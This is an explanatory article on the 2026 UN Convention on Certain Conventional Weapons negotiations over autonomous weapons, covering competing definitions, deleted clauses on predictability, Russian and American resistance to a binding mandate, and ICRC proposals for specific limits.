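The UN definition is broader than the American one in one respect. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to define the weapons by purpose or main function. Anduril's Altius drone can attack by itself but reportedly waits for an operator's decision, so it could fall under the UN definition even while its users operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

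The two definitions nearly match on groups of targets. In den Bosch said that a "specific group of targets" means one the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If the attackers name only a class of targets and the weapon selects targets from that class, the weapon counts as autonomous.

States disagreed about whether the clause on human control added anything to the law. According to *CCW Report*, a newsletter by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the chair moved the clause from a part of the draft about existing IHL to a part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. That suggested a new obligation. On the last day, however, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon. It also understood the text to allow a weapon to act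 by itself within mission limits that a person had authorised.

Most of the deleted clauses concerned design. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked states to keep them, because a human can't exercise much control over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the requirements for testing, and for predictable and reliable targeting, as essential to meaningful human control.

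The argument for deleting these words was that some delegations didn't regard them as agreed terms in IHL and had no shared interpretation of them. The chair acknowledged this on 3 September, according to the transcript of that session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Predictable" could mean that an engineer can forecast each movement or only that the weapon stays inside its search area. The chair had tried to meet the objection by defining the terms more clearly. He had also weakened a clause on understanding to require only that people can understand a weapon, because it is hard to ensure that they do.

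The American deletions are still odd, because the Pentagon demands much the same of its own weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that relevant staff can audit and explain, and includes the Pentagon's principles that military AI should be "traceable" and "reliable". American officials evidently accept these as design goals, but objected to including them in a text that could become the basis of a treaty, which other states could use to judge American weapons.

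According to IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. The dropped clause on human review of targets would probably have had the greatest effect on operators. If it required a person to review each target just before the attack, it would have ruled out most weapons that select their own targets, including ships' guns in automatic mode. If reviewing the target type beforehand was enough, it would have added little to what commanders already do.

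### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

The September text only listed elements and left their legal status open. The convention's 128 parties, meeting in Geneva from 16 November, were then to decide whether to turn it into law. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The expert group had met for only 30 days in three years.

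Anews reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference. But Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the makers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement. This seems to conflict with Bot Mutiny's summary, which names France and Germany among the 50 states calling for negotiations.

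Russia led the resistance. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it had argued at a preparatory meeting in September that IHL already applies in full, that nobody had given convincing reasons for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose how to exercise that control.

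Under the convention's consensus rule, a single objection can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. By his account, the proposals went through these stages:

1. Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
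3. Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" because its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold thinks that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a compromise. But it also mentions an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the proposal, pointing out that states can agree on whole treaties in 15 months.

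Under the final decision, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

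The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the result as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The criticism seems a fair description of the text, which commits nobody to any rule. But the mandate requires the group to produce an instrument, whereas its previous task was only to formulate elements of one.

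### Is existing law enough?

Those who think so can point out that IHL already forbids the attacks people fear most. A commander who sends a munition over farmland without checking for tractors has failed to take precautions, and a new treaty would only prohibit the same act again. A single rule about control might also fit some weapons badly, since a ship's gun needs different limits from a mine. And if Russia and the United States stayed out of a treaty, it would mostly bind states that were already careful.

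Supporters of new law reply that general duties leave too much for each state to decide. At the preparatory meeting, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both the drone maker who boasted that everything in a selected area would be dead and a naval officer who keeps helicopters out of a gun's range could claim to exercise human control. Before anyone is killed, a court has few measurable limits in IHL for distinguishing between the two.

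The ICRC has proposed two more specific rules. One would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it goes back to carrying commuters. A weapon that recognises the bus by its shape can't detect that change. It is much less likely to encounter a tank that has become civilian, although it might still misidentify a tractor as a tank.

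The other rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Wounded and surrendering soldiers have legal protection, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk attacking them. Better image recognition won't necessarily show whether a soldier lying in a ditch is hiding, wounded or waiting to shoot, though it may help software recognise raised hands. Defenders of these weapons could argue that frightened soldiers miss raised hands too.

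Rules like these are a much better reason for new law than another general demand for human control. They remove particular judgments that machines are likely to get wrong, and designers can build to them. They would also restrict armed forces less than they might seem to, because missile defences and most anti-tank weapons could stay in use. The July draft contained neither rule, although earlier versions had included the limit to objects that are military by nature. A treaty that only repeated the September text would give commanders and designers little guidance beyond what they already get from IHL and their own legal reviews.

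States that want stronger rules could negotiate outside the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, and the Assembly can decide by vote. When the CCW failed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, a group of governments wrote their own treaty in 2008. More than 100 states have joined it, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine.
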